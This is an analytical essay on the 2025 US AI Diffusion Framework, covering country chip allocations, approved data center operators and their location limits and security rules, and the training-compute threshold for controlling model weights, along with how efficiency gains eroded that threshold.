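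The GB300 does show a smaller problem with using TPP as the unit. By Nvidia's published speeds, the chip reaches a TPP of 60,000 only in 4-bit arithmetic. At 16 bits, its TPP is about 40,000. The regulations use the highest value, but developers have trained most models with numbers longer than 4 bits. A country that used its whole allocation on GB300s would have had about a third less 16-bit computing power than one that used the same allocation on H100s.

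The allocation would have shrunk relative to the market as everyone else bought more chips. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, uses data through mid-2026 to estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. At that rate, it doubled twice between the start of 2025 and the middle of 2026, so a full allocation would have been four times smaller relative to quarterly sales than when BIS set it. If the trend continued, it would have been 16 times smaller by the end of 2027.

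BIS expected rapid growth. It scheduled an eightfold increase, from early 2025 to 2027, in the computing power an approved Tier 2 operator could install in a country, but kept the country allocation flat. It also said the allocations would encourage companies to qualify for approval. The allocation's shrinking size relative to the limit for approved operators was therefore part of the pressure on buyers to accept BIS's security conditions, though a government that saw only the fixed number could reasonably conclude that BIS planned to leave its country behind.

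### Enough chips for a large training run

How far behind would the allocation have kept a country? The framework's own threshold of 10^26 training operations gives one way to judge. Suppose a single developer gets the whole allocation, installs it as one cluster and trains in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed, a plausible rate for a well-run project:

1. Dividing the allocation by the bit length gives the peak speed: 790,000,000 / 16 = 49,375,000 trillion operations per second, or 4.94 × 10^19.
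2. At 40% utilization, the cluster performs 4.94 × 10^19 × 0.4 = 1.98 × 10^19 operations per second.
3. The run takes 10^26 / (1.98 × 10^19) = 5.06 million seconds, or about 59 days.

With a doubled allocation it would take about a month. The allocation was also large compared with what earlier models used. CSIS says that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on roughly 25,000 A100s and that 50,000 H100s have more than double that computing power. The gap is wider in TPP, since 25,000 A100s at 4,992 each total about 125 million, less than a sixth of the allocation.

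BIS wrote that the allocation would let buyers in Tier 2 develop any model short of the frontier. In the same rule, it described models trained with 10^26 operations as the next generation and said they would significantly lower the barriers to activities that threatened US security. By this calculation, one Tier 2 country could have trained such a model in two months and then started on another. CSIS says the rule aimed to keep Tier 2 at least a generation behind, but BIS used that phrase to describe the limits on approved operators.

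The allocation could keep a country behind the frontier only if the leaders moved on to much larger training runs, and more efficient training methods would have weakened its effect. Egan estimates in *Global Compute and National Security* that the computation needed for a given capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations at the end of 2027 would match the capability of a run of more than 2 × 10^27 operations at the start of 2025.

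The allocation restricted how much AI development a country could support with its own hardware. A developer that used all 49,900 chips for two months to train a model would have left none for its own experiments, for competitors in the same country or for running the finished model. A company like OpenAI trains models, runs experiments and serves finished models at the same time. A Tier 2 government that wanted a national champion could have had one large training project, but without approved operators it would have struggled to build an industry around it.

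The allocation also did not limit the use of AI. BIS placed no new restrictions on access to models through applications or programming interfaces, so a bank in Warsaw could still query a model running on chips in Virginia. The caps were therefore less harmful to ordinary users than critics sometimes implied. The arrangement also left Tier 2 countries dependent on foreign data centers, which was one of their objections.

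### The case for limiting volume

Heim's *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), published by RAND the day after the rule became public, presents the rule as an attempt to reconcile three goals that seem to compete: keeping the United States and its partners ahead in AI, controlling the security risks, and letting other countries benefit. Heim sees computing power as the point where the government can apply pressure. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues in its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that every major AI company is short of computing power, both to develop models and to deploy them widely. It concludes that controlling computing power is the most promising way to steer AI capability toward the United States and its partners.

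Supporters also thought the limits would affect few countries. In the podcast by Frazier and colleagues, Heim said most of the world had never planned a cluster of 100,000 chips, which costs billions of dollars. The SemiAnalysis data that CSIS used support his claim. More than half of the world's AI data center capacity was in the United States, and more than three-quarters was in the United States and Tier 1 countries combined. BIS expected the rule to add only about 800 filings to its workload.

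This is good evidence that the caps would have done little immediate harm, but it also weakens the case for them. If hardly any country was near 50,000 chips, a uniform limit on about 150 countries mostly offended governments that would never have reached it.

Defenders also expected the caps to reduce diversion. Smugglers get their chips from lawful buyers, so CSIS describes the caps as a way to reduce the surplus hardware that could end up in China. This is doubtful because about 150 country allocations of 49,900 H100s each add up to roughly 7.5 million chips. Someone could divert 20,000 chips from a single country's allocation, or a smaller number from buyers using the small-order exception.

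The license requirement suited the problem better than the cap. For each large sale, it gave BIS a named owner, a purchase order and a chance to ask questions before the chips shipped. A cap adds protection mainly where one country imports far more chips than its own companies can use. Even then, BIS would have to check that the chips stayed where the buyer said they were. Janet Egan, also on the podcast, pointed out that BIS reportedly had too little money for its existing work, and that the framework added much more.

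The most convincing reason for the caps is the leverage they gave the United States. A month before the rule, *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) described competing strategies for exporting American AI, including using exports to win concessions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), which published that paper, then described the framework as an effort to formalize this approach and turn chips into a diplomatic tool. Governments had to offer assurances to double their allocations, and companies had to accept security standards to get more chips than their country's allocation allowed.

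Before the framework, officials had negotiated such terms case by case and in private. Heim cited the partnership between Microsoft and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, whose plans for new data centers needed US approval. The framework made the conditions public in advance. Egan found this openness striking, because governments usually make national security decisions in private. It also created a political problem, because a country that might have accepted a quiet refusal now saw its lower status published.

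### Resentment, and the effect on Malaysia

Egan agreed that the rule would have little practical effect on most countries at first, but she disagreed with Heim about how much that mattered. She argued that Washington was telling other sovereign states that it would decide the future of AI. CSIS similarly argues that forbidding a country to compete is different from telling it that it would never win, and that richer Tier 2 countries would look for ways to depend less on the United States. Harithas imagined a group of them developing modest AI chips good enough for industrial and commercial uses.

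Egan doubted that many governments would pay for this. The supply chain for advanced chips is extremely narrow, and Western countries had complained for years about depending on China for critical minerals without doing much to change it. She expected the loss of trust to do more damage in other technologies, where buyers have alternatives. Neither prediction was properly tested, because BIS abandoned the framework before any country could reach its limit.

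Malaysia had more to lose than most countries. Its data center capacity was 100 megawatts (MW) in 2023. Forecasts cited by CSIS put it at about 3,500 MW by 2027 and ranked Malaysia as the third-largest data center country as early as 2026. Nearly half of the 2027 capacity was intended for the latest Nvidia hardware. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so Malaysia's entire chip allocation would have needed about 64 MW before cooling, or less than 2% of the 2027 capacity.

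Approved operators could have brought in more chips, but the owners of the new buildings would have had to attract them as tenants or win approval themselves. Developers finance these buildings with large loans and count on customers moving in quickly. Harithas warned that even a short delay could leave developers repaying loans on empty halls, and that halls with cooling and power for the newest chips would be a poor investment if they had to house older ones.

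But some of that demand was what BIS was trying to control. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, expected to lease 628 MW in Malaysia by 2027. The headquarters test did not stop it from renting advanced chips there from a Malaysian owner, but the allocation would have limited how many chips such an owner could import. The allocation would have restricted a Malaysian university or a Japanese carmaker's local research center in the same way, because the limit applied regardless of who used the chips.

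According to CSIS, India was the next most exposed country, with about 3,000 MW planned. More of its projects involved large American cloud companies, which had a better chance of approval. Much of the displaced investment would probably have gone to Tier 1 countries. Australia looked like the main beneficiary, with about 3,000 MW planned and plenty of energy. Rhodium Group objects that some caps went against market logic, since companies look for sites with cheap power and fast construction, which are often in Tier 2.

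In April 2025, CNAS, the think tank where Egan works, proposed a narrower version (CNAS, 2025). It would have kept cap-like limits for countries that might overtake the United States in AI, naming the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and left small purchases easy everywhere. This proposal fits the evidence better than a uniform cap. Few Tier 2 governments had both the money and the energy for frontier clusters, while G42 and its data center company Khazna alone were planning about 5,000 MW across the Middle East. But the United States would have found it harder to defend a limit to two partners it had singled out than a cap that applied to 150 countries, and both partners had strong bargaining positions.

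## The 2025 framework: approved data center operators

A company that wanted more chips than a country's allocation allowed could ask BIS to approve it as a validated end user. An approved operator could receive chips without a license for each shipment, and its chips did not count against the country's allocation. In return, it accepted limits on where it put its chips, security rules for its buildings and staff, and US inspections of its records.

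### From factories in China to data centers

BIS created this status in 2007. The Federal Register's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) describes a list of vetted companies that could receive specified items without a license. The rest of the rule dealt with exports to China. The program later covered India too. By 2024 the list included Chinese sites of the American chip designer AMD and the chipmaking equipment company Applied Materials.

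BIS extended the program to data centers in October 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). Operators could apply for approval in the countries BIS had added to the chip controls a year earlier, except those in Country Group D:5. A committee from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments would review each applicant, and the host government had to assure the United States that the operator would use the technology safely. BIS would then set conditions based on the risk, but it set no general limit on how many chips an operator could receive.

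The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said operators in the program would meet strict requirements up front, which would spare exporters many individual licenses. It expected only about ten applications. BIS had not named any approved operators when the rule took effect, according to Nixon Peabody's *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* (2024).

Three months later, the framework required licenses worldwide, which made approval useful to operators across Tier 2. It also split the program into universal and national status. Under both, the owner of the chips had to apply, and any other company that ran them needed its own approval.

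### Universal status and the location ratios

Companies headquartered in Tier 1, including American ones, could apply for universal status. With a single approval, a company could build data centers anywhere outside Tier 3. BIS aimed to decide on complete applications within 30 days and promised not to add requirements beyond a published list. Approved operators had to give 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new data center.

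The Bureau of Industry and Security allowed each of these operators to place at most 25% of its total AI computing power outside Tier 1, and at most 7% in any one Tier 2 country. An American operator also had to keep at least 50% in the United States. The total was the aggregate TPP of all the upper-band chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned, including chips in its home country.

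Suppose an American cloud company owns one million H100-equivalents, or about 15.8 billion TPP. Its limits are:

| Location | Maximum share | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Any one Tier 2 country | 7% | 70,000 |
| All Tier 2 countries together | 25% | 250,000 |
| Everywhere outside the United States | 50% | 500,000 |

If the company concentrates on Malaysia, it reaches the 7% limit first, at 70,000. It can put another 70,000 each in India and Brazil, for a total of 210,000, which leaves only 40,000 for a fourth country under the 25% limit. Once it has filled that Tier 2 share, it can still place 250,000 in countries like Germany and Japan before reaching the 50% limit.

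These figures assume that the total stays at one million. If the company starts with a million H100-equivalents in the United States and buys new ones for Malaysia, each purchase also raises the total, so the company can add about 75,300 (7% of 1,075,300). After that, every chip it adds in Malaysia requires about 13 more elsewhere. An operator could therefore keep expanding in a Tier 2 country as long as it built much faster in other places.

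The 50% requirement applied only to American companies. A French operator with universal status could keep all its chips in France, or most of them in Japan, and none in the United States. It faced the same 7% and 25% limits in Tier 2 as American companies.

### National status and the quarterly ceilings

National status was mainly for companies from Tier 2, though BIS opened it to companies from anywhere outside Tier 3 "with certain limitations". An operator needed a separate approval for each country. BIS set no deadline for its decisions. It could add requirements for risky locations and could ask the host government for assurances before deciding.

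Instead of ratios, BIS set a ceiling on how much computing power each operator could have installed in each country. The ceiling rose over time:

| Period | Ceiling in TPP | H100-equivalents | Fleet needed for the same number under the 7% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 | 570,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 | 1.4 million |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 | 3.9 million |
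| All of 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 | 4.6 million |

BIS seems to have derived each ceiling from a number of H100s, because every ceiling is a round number multiplied by 15,825, almost exactly the H100's TPP. The ceiling grew by the equivalent of 20,000 H100s a quarter until early 2026 and by 50,000 a quarter for the rest of that year. It rose once more at the start of 2027 and then stayed flat.

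BIS said it had studied the clusters needed to train the largest models and how fast they would grow. It set the ceilings about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. The 100,000 chips allowed at the end of 2025 therefore imply a leading cluster of about 100,000 chips at the end of 2024. Because the ceiling stayed the same during 2027, an approved operator would have fallen further behind that year if the leading clusters kept growing.

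A cluster one generation behind could still train a powerful model. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, 320,000 H100s perform 10^26 operations in about nine days. BIS therefore directly barred approved operators from training outside Tier 1, without permission, any model above the framework's threshold for controlled weights. They also needed permission to rent out capacity for such training to a company from outside Tier 1. An operator could adapt an existing model above the threshold if the extra training took no more than 25% of the original operations.

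The ban on training mattered because the ceilings did not limit a country's total. Several approved operators could work in the same country, each with its own ceiling, so five of them could together have had 1.6 million H100-equivalents there in 2027. The ban was the only obstacle to a customer who tried to combine their capacity.

### What operators had to do

The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the conditions for approval in 19 numbered paragraphs, which resembled the rules for a defense contractor. An operator's data centers had to meet the security requirements of FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the program that approves cloud services for US government agencies, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. Server halls could not have windows. The site needed either a guard patrol at all hours or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response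 time, and the operator had to plan for the possible seizure of the chips.

The operator also had to arrange a secure chain of custody with the supplier for chips on their way to the site, check deliveries against the inventory and report any theft or loss within 30 days. It needed a disposal process that BIS could verify, since a discarded AI chip may still work for another buyer.

The main concern with controlled model weights was theft over a network. The operator had to keep the weights on devices that held no other organization's data and limit how fast information could leave through each connection. If someone could copy the weights through a connection in six months or less, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined interface, such as one that accepts questions and returns answers. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up 1,000 GB, so a thief could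 copy it in six months at about 63 kilobytes per second, which is slower than almost any ordinary network connection.

The conditions also allowed a facility in Tier 2 to hold such weights only if a company from Tier 1 owned or operated it. A Malaysian company with national status could therefore install hundreds of thousands of chips at home but could not host the largest closed models on them unless a Tier 1 company ran the facility. This was a serious handicap for a cloud business, because customers often choose a cloud provider for the models it offers.

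Anyone with unescorted access to a data center had to pass a background check. The operator had to deny such access to people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another Tier 3 country, or for a company on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organizations subject to special license requirements. A former employee of Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company on the list, could therefore enter a server hall only with an escort. People who had worked for other Chinese companies needed extra checks for continuing ties.

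The operator also had to show that it, its parents and its subsidiaries did not depend on powerful AI chips or specified networking equipment from companies headquartered in Tier 3, or on suppliers that the US telecommunications regulator had listed as security risks. A Gulf company, for example, could not build one data center with Nvidia chips and have a sister company build another with Huawei's.

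Investment from Tier 3 also came under scrutiny. Operators had to report Chinese shareholders and lenders, except for stakes in companies listed on Tier 1 stock exchanges that were below 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower. In a company worth $100 billion, $1 million is 0.001%, so the exemption covered only tiny stakes in the companies most likely to qualify.

National operators faced stricter customer checks than universal operators. They had to give BIS a list of current and potential customers when they applied, and a list of current customers twice a year. Under the October 2024 rule, BIS had asked every approved operator for this information, along with how each customer used its capacity. The 2025 framework dropped the customer list for universal operators. All operators still had to keep usage logs and prevent their data centers from being used by Tier 3 militaries and intelligence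 services or for repression.

Every operator had to file two kinds of report. Those due each January and July covered the controlled items it had received, and those due each February and August accounted for the chips at each facility, including any that had failed or gone missing. National applicants also had to explain how they could verify that chips had stayed in the approved country. BIS suggested using ping times, the time a message takes to reach a machine and return. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, so a machine that answers a secure server in Kuala Lumpur within 2 milliseconds is at most 200 km away. A reply from Shanghai would take at least 37 milliseconds. The test can therefore rule out China, but it can't rule out the nearest part of Sumatra, in Indonesia.

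### Operators as enforcers

Harithas (2025) describes the intended result as a flow of chips into "narrow, auditable corridors". BIS has too few people to follow every server, but an operator controls the building, knows its customers, and is likely to notice when a rack goes missing. Under the framework, BIS could revoke an operator's status in one country or worldwide, which gave operators a strong reason to act on what they knew.

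An operator that let 1,000 H100s go to a Chinese buyer would receive about $25 million at the CSIS price of roughly $25,000 per chip. The hypothetical American company above could have 250,000 H100-equivalents in Tier 2, worth more than $6 billion at that price, and would risk its ability to add more or replace them. A small reseller that exists only to move a few shipments has much less to lose. Approval was therefore a better defense against diversion than the country allocation, which limited the number of chips without giving anyone a reason to watch them.

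The threat of revocation would have been hardest to carry out against the largest operators. Stopping a major cloud company from adding chips in dozens of countries would have hurt hospitals, banks and governments that had done nothing wrong. A threat to revoke approval in a single country was more credible, but carrying it out would have harmed the operator less.

BIS also relied on operators to count their own chips. The outside assessor certified security, and no condition required an independent count. US officials could inspect sites and records and compare an operator's reports with export filings. *New BIS License Types C76* (2025) assigned separate codes in those filings to shipments under universal and national authorizations. But the filings cover only exports from the United States, so they omit servers shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia.

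The conditions banned operators from renting capacity to companies from outside Tier 1 for the largest training runs, but expressly allowed them to rent it for running finished models. An operator that complied with the conditions could therefore still serve a Chinese company, a gap that BIS revisited in its November 2026 rule on remote access.

### The large cloud companies and Oracle

The title of a SemiAnalysis article, "Microsoft Regulatory Capture, Oracle Tears", contains two complaints about the framework. Regulatory capture means that a regulation ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. The article describes approved status as mainly a route for large American cloud companies and names Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

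The ratios favored larger companies. A company with five million H100-equivalents could put 350,000 in Malaysia, while one with 200,000 could put only 14,000 there. Compliance costs also favored larger companies, since an assessment costs a small operator a larger share of its revenue. Companies that sold cloud services to US agencies at the FedRAMP High level had already done much of the compliance work.

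The quantity limits were often more generous to local operators than to American ones. A Malaysian company with no chips anywhere else could install up to 100,000 in Malaysia by the end of 2025 under national status, while an American company would have needed a worldwide fleet of 1.4 million to do the same under universal status. But a local company with plenty of chips could still struggle to compete, because the Americans had a deadline for their applications and a fixed list of requirements, could keep their customer lists private, and could host the most advanced closed models.

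Oracle, an American software company with a smaller cloud business than those three, was expanding in Malaysia, and critics said its plans would breach the 7% limit. This is plausible because, at 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, a 100 MW site could power roughly 80,000 H100s, ignoring the power needed for cooling. A company with that many chips at one site would need 1.1 million worldwide to stay within 7%, and probably only the very largest companies were close to that in early 2025. Whether Oracle would have broken the limit depends on how many chips it planned for Malaysia and how many it owned worldwide, figures that cloud companies rarely publish.

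One reply is that Oracle could have applied for national status in Malaysia, where the ceiling would have reached about 80,000 chips in the third quarter of 2025, though it would have given up the faster decision and had to disclose its customers. Another reply is that BIS meant to keep companies from concentrating their chips in one Tier 2 country. Companies were most likely to do so in Malaysia, so a limit that affected no projects there would have had little purpose.

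Neither reply explains why the limit should depend on the owner's size. The risk from 80,000 chips in Malaysia is no smaller when the owner has another million in Texas. A larger company may have better security, but BIS already imposed the same security conditions on everyone. A ratio does have a practical advantage because the limit grows with the industry, whereas BIS would have had to keep revising a fixed number. BIS could have combined the two by giving every universal operator a minimum allowance in each country, equal to the national ceiling. That would have removed most of Oracle's problem without letting a company of its size have more chips in Malaysia than a local rival.

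### Whether the ratios had a precedent

Critics also objected that export law had never used location ratios, though much of the program was familiar. Licenses routinely specify a quantity and a destination, and validated end users had been limited to named sites long before the framework. The 2018 export control act allows BIS to require "licenses or other authorizations", which gives it room to attach conditions. Approval was also voluntary, and BIS said that a rejected applicant would face no new license requirement and could still apply for ordinary licenses. That assurance means less than it seems to, because the framework itself had just created the license requirement that approval helped companies avoid.

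The ratios, which had no equivalent in the October 2024 version of the program, made a company's right to export depend on chips that never left the United States. Suppose the invented company retires 100,000 old chips in Texas. Its total falls to 900,000 and its limit for one Tier 2 country falls to 63,000, so its 70,000 chips in Malaysia are now over the limit even though it has exported no more chips. Under the rule, an operator could not "transfer or install" more than 7%, which left it unclear whether retiring chips at home could count as a violation. There was less doubt about the 50% requirement, because BIS measured it on fixed reporting dates.

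A rule for a new technology needs an explanation if it has no precedent, though the lack of precedent is not a good reason to reject it. BIS justified the national ceilings by citing the size of training clusters. It gave no comparable reason for the 7%, 25% and 50% figures, so companies had no way to argue that a different figure would serve the same purpose.

CustomsMobile's copy of the federal regulations still included the guidelines for approved operators, in *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, in August 2026, more than a year after BIS stopped enforcing the framework.

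## The 2025 framework: a training-compute threshold for model weights

The framework's chip limits restricted where developers could train the largest models, and BIS also added a control on the finished models. Entry 4E091 on the control list covered the "parameters" (the model weights) of an AI model trained with 10^26 or more "operations", as quoted by JD Supra, which republishes law firms' notices. If a company kept such weights private, it needed a license to send them to any other country, even Canada, unless an exception applied.

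The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose to control weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. Developers often publish a model's architecture, and a rival can reverse-engineer an unpublished one more easily than it can train new weights. BIS argued that exporting a model raises the risk of theft even when the recipient is a vetted company in an allied country, but it accepted that American developers may need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. It therefore tried to confine foreign copies to well-guarded facilities. The entry added no security requirements for weights stored in the United States, though these could also be stolen over a network.

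### Why BIS counted operations

BIS wanted to control the most capable models, but there is no agreed way to measure capability. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) quotes BIS as calling the number of operations used in training a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, and Perkins Coie attributes the threshold of 10^26 operations to that judgment. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had already used the same number to decide which models developers had to report.

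There was good evidence at the time for using training compute as a proxy for a model's capability. Leading developers had increased their training compute by many orders of magnitude over ten years, and their models had improved greatly. When one developer trains two models with the same methods, the model trained with more compute will usually be better. Compute is a less reliable guide when comparing models from different developers or different years, because their methods differ.

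Outsiders can estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

**Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

A model performs about two operations per parameter to process a token. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or 38% of the threshold. Companies that train the largest closed models rarely publish parameter or token counts, so the example above the threshold is hypothetical. A model with one trillion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would take 6 × 10^12 × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and its developer would have needed a license to export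 the weights.

The formula can also be used to calculate how many training tokens a model would need to reach the threshold. According to *AI Open Weight Models*, a page of notes on a personal website, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion at a time. To reach 10^26 operations, DeepSeek would have had to train it on 10^26 / (6 × 49 × 10^9) = 340 trillion tokens, about 22 times as many as Meta used for Llama. The model is almost certainly below the threshold. Mistakenly counting all 1.6 trillion parameters would put it above the threshold at little more than 10 trillion tokens.

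### Fine-tuned models

Most developers train a model in stages. After pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, they may fine-tune it on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. Entry 4E091 also counted later training such as fine-tuning, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). If a company had used 9.5 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 6 × 10^24 for fine-tuning, the total would have been 1.01 × 10^26 and the model would have been controlled.

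BIS also had to account for the possibility that a company abroad could fine-tune a controlled model for a day and present the result as a new model trained with very few operations. Under a note in the regulations, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, foreign-made weights remain controlled after fine-tuning or quantization, which stores the weights as shorter numbers to save memory.

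Under the 25% limit on fine-tuning, approved operators in Tier 2 could fine-tune a model at the threshold with up to 2.5 × 10^25 operations, about two-thirds of the compute used to train Llama 3.1. This limit was generous, given that BIS did not trust these companies to train such a model from scratch.

### Published weights and a moving line

Entry 4E091 did not cover published model weights. According to the law firm Thompson Hine, BIS also excluded any closed model less powerful than the most advanced open-weight model, even if its training exceeded 10^26 operations. This makes sense because restricting a model adds little security when a better one is free to download. The threshold for closed models was supposed to rise as open models improved.

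The text of the regulation is harder to apply than the law firm's summary because it compares numbers of operations. It excluded a closed model if the developer had used fewer operations than "the number needed" to train a model as capable as the best published one. If that number is 5 × 10^26, a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations is excluded. But if better methods reduce the number to 8 × 10^25 a year later, and "needed" refers to current methods, the closed model becomes subject to the control even though neither model has changed.

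The comparison also depended on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to score models. One paragraph refers to an "aggregate" of widely used benchmarks and another to an "average". A developer could classify its own model or ask BIS to confirm that it was below the threshold. Two honest developers could choose different benchmarks and disagree about which published model was best, so asking BIS would probably have been worthwhile in any close case.

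### Models trained outside the United States

BIS wanted the control to cover foreign developers too, so it wrote a foreign direct product rule for weights. It works by treating a data center like a factory:

1. An Nvidia chip made in Taiwan is subject to US export controls because its factory uses American technology.
2. A data center abroad that contains such chips counts as a plant with a controlled "major component".
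3. Closed weights above the threshold that come out of that plant are subject to US controls, wherever they go next.

A French company that trained a closed model in Paris on H100s, using 1.2 × 10^26 operations, would have needed US permission to send the weights to a Brazilian customer's server in São Paulo, even if no American had worked on the model. Gibson Dunn called the rule's scope "breathtaking" and expected few closed models to fall outside it.

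The law firm also doubted that BIS could enforce the rule. It thought BIS already claimed authority over more foreign products than it could police, and that it was unclear how foreign developers would learn of the rule or whether they would accept it. Customs officers can inspect a shipment of servers, but BIS has no comparable way to detect model weights being sent from Paris to São Paulo. BIS's practical leverage over the French company was that it would want to buy more Nvidia chips.

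That hold was weakest over Chinese developers, and a gap in the rule helped them. The rule applied only to weights from data centers with chips in listed entries such as 3A090, and Nvidia's H20 was just outside that entry. A cluster of 100,000 H20s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed could perform 10^26 operations in about six and a half months. BIS would have had no jurisdiction over the resulting model, although it claimed jurisdiction over the one from Paris.

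BIS also keeps a list of "red flags", signs that a transaction may break the rules, and it added one for cloud providers that help a customer from outside Tier 1 train a model above the threshold. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights and, if so, apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. An Indian company could therefore have rented chips in Texas to train a large closed model, but BIS would normally have refused a license to export the weights to India.

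### Who could receive controlled weights

The license exception for close partners also covered weights. The recipient had to be headquartered in Tier 1, which for this purpose included the United States, and had to store the weights outside Tier 3 in a building that met the main security conditions for approved operators. Otherwise BIS reviewed applications under these default answers:

| Recipient's headquarters | Closed weights above the threshold | Data center chips |
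|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Exception, or presumption of approval | Exception, or presumption of approval |
| Tier 2 | Presumption of denial | Presumption of approval up to the country allocation |
| Tier 3 | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

The location of the recipient's headquarters mattered more than the location of the server. Microsoft could have stored a controlled model in its own secure data center in Brazil without a license, but an application to export the same model to a Brazilian bank would have faced a presumption of denial. The bank could still have queried the model over the internet.

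Tier 2 buyers faced a much stricter policy for weights than for chips. This is reasonable, because a company with 100 chips can do far less than one with 100,000, so BIS could allow small chip orders and refuse very large ones. It could not limit weights by quantity in this way, since a single copy contains the whole model.

Under US export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. An American developer might therefore have needed a license to let an Indian engineer work on its own model. Large AI companies badly needed relief from this requirement, and BIS waived it for permanent regular employees of Tier 1 companies, whatever their nationality. As a result, the entry did little to prevent theft by insiders, apart from the background checks at foreign data centers.

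The exception, like the guidelines for approved operators, was still in the federal regulations in August 2026, according to eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*. BIS repealed entry 4E091 three months later.

### Frontier models below the line

Developers have since gone well past the generation of models that BIS associated with 10^26 operations, often using fewer operations than that. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer reported that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Anthropic normally keeps such figures secret.

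*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the count includes the later stages of training. A reply by Vladimir Nesov notes that the word "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. If they did, entry 4E091 would have covered Anthropic's most capable models in 2026 but missed others nearly as capable, although BIS had meant to control all closed models at that level.

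The main reason is that developers now get more from each operation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Egan estimates that the number of operations needed halves every eight months, which is equivalent to a 2.8-fold improvement a year. The table shows how many operations a developer would need at each rate to match a model trained with 10^26 operations in January 2025.

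| Date | Sixfold a year | Egan's rate |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| January 2026 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| January 2027 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| January 2028 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 4.4 × 10^24 |

The two columns differ widely, and either rate could change. If the aim is to control the same level of capability, the 2025 threshold would be eight times too high after two years at Egan's slower rate, and 36 times too high at the faster one.

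The framework's small-order exception allowed a buyer about 1,700 H100s a year. Those chips would have needed almost five years for a training run of 10^26 operations. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about seven weeks by January 2027.

Gibson Dunn had expected BIS to raise the threshold over time. That would have made sense if BIS only wanted to control the leading models and those models kept requiring much larger training runs. If BIS was worried about what a model could do, such as help someone build a chemical weapon, it had to lower the threshold. A model does not become less dangerous because better ones exist. BIS gave both reasons for the control and never said which should determine the threshold.

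Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold, 10^25, since June 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The company had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California law on large AI developers. A tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of progress at sixfold a year, and Anthropic proposed it 17 months after BIS published the framework. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to bring in more Claude models than rival ones, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

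### Capability that the count leaves out

Some of the efficiency gain comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards the attempts that succeed. Kaplan compared OpenAI's models on two measures. One was pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, so lower is better. The other was an index of capability that Anthropic calculates from benchmarks. The figures appear in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

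| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models were almost equal after pretraining, but o3 scored far higher in the end. Scores for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also rose, though less, from 130 to 133 to 140, with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5, a larger model, predicted text better than any other in the table but scored below o1.

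Kaplan used these numbers to argue against a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist to base safety limits on pretraining loss. They are weaker evidence against entry 4E091, which included reinforcement learning in its total. But the entry counted every operation equally, and a developer could get a much better model for the same total by moving operations from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the move to reasoning models.

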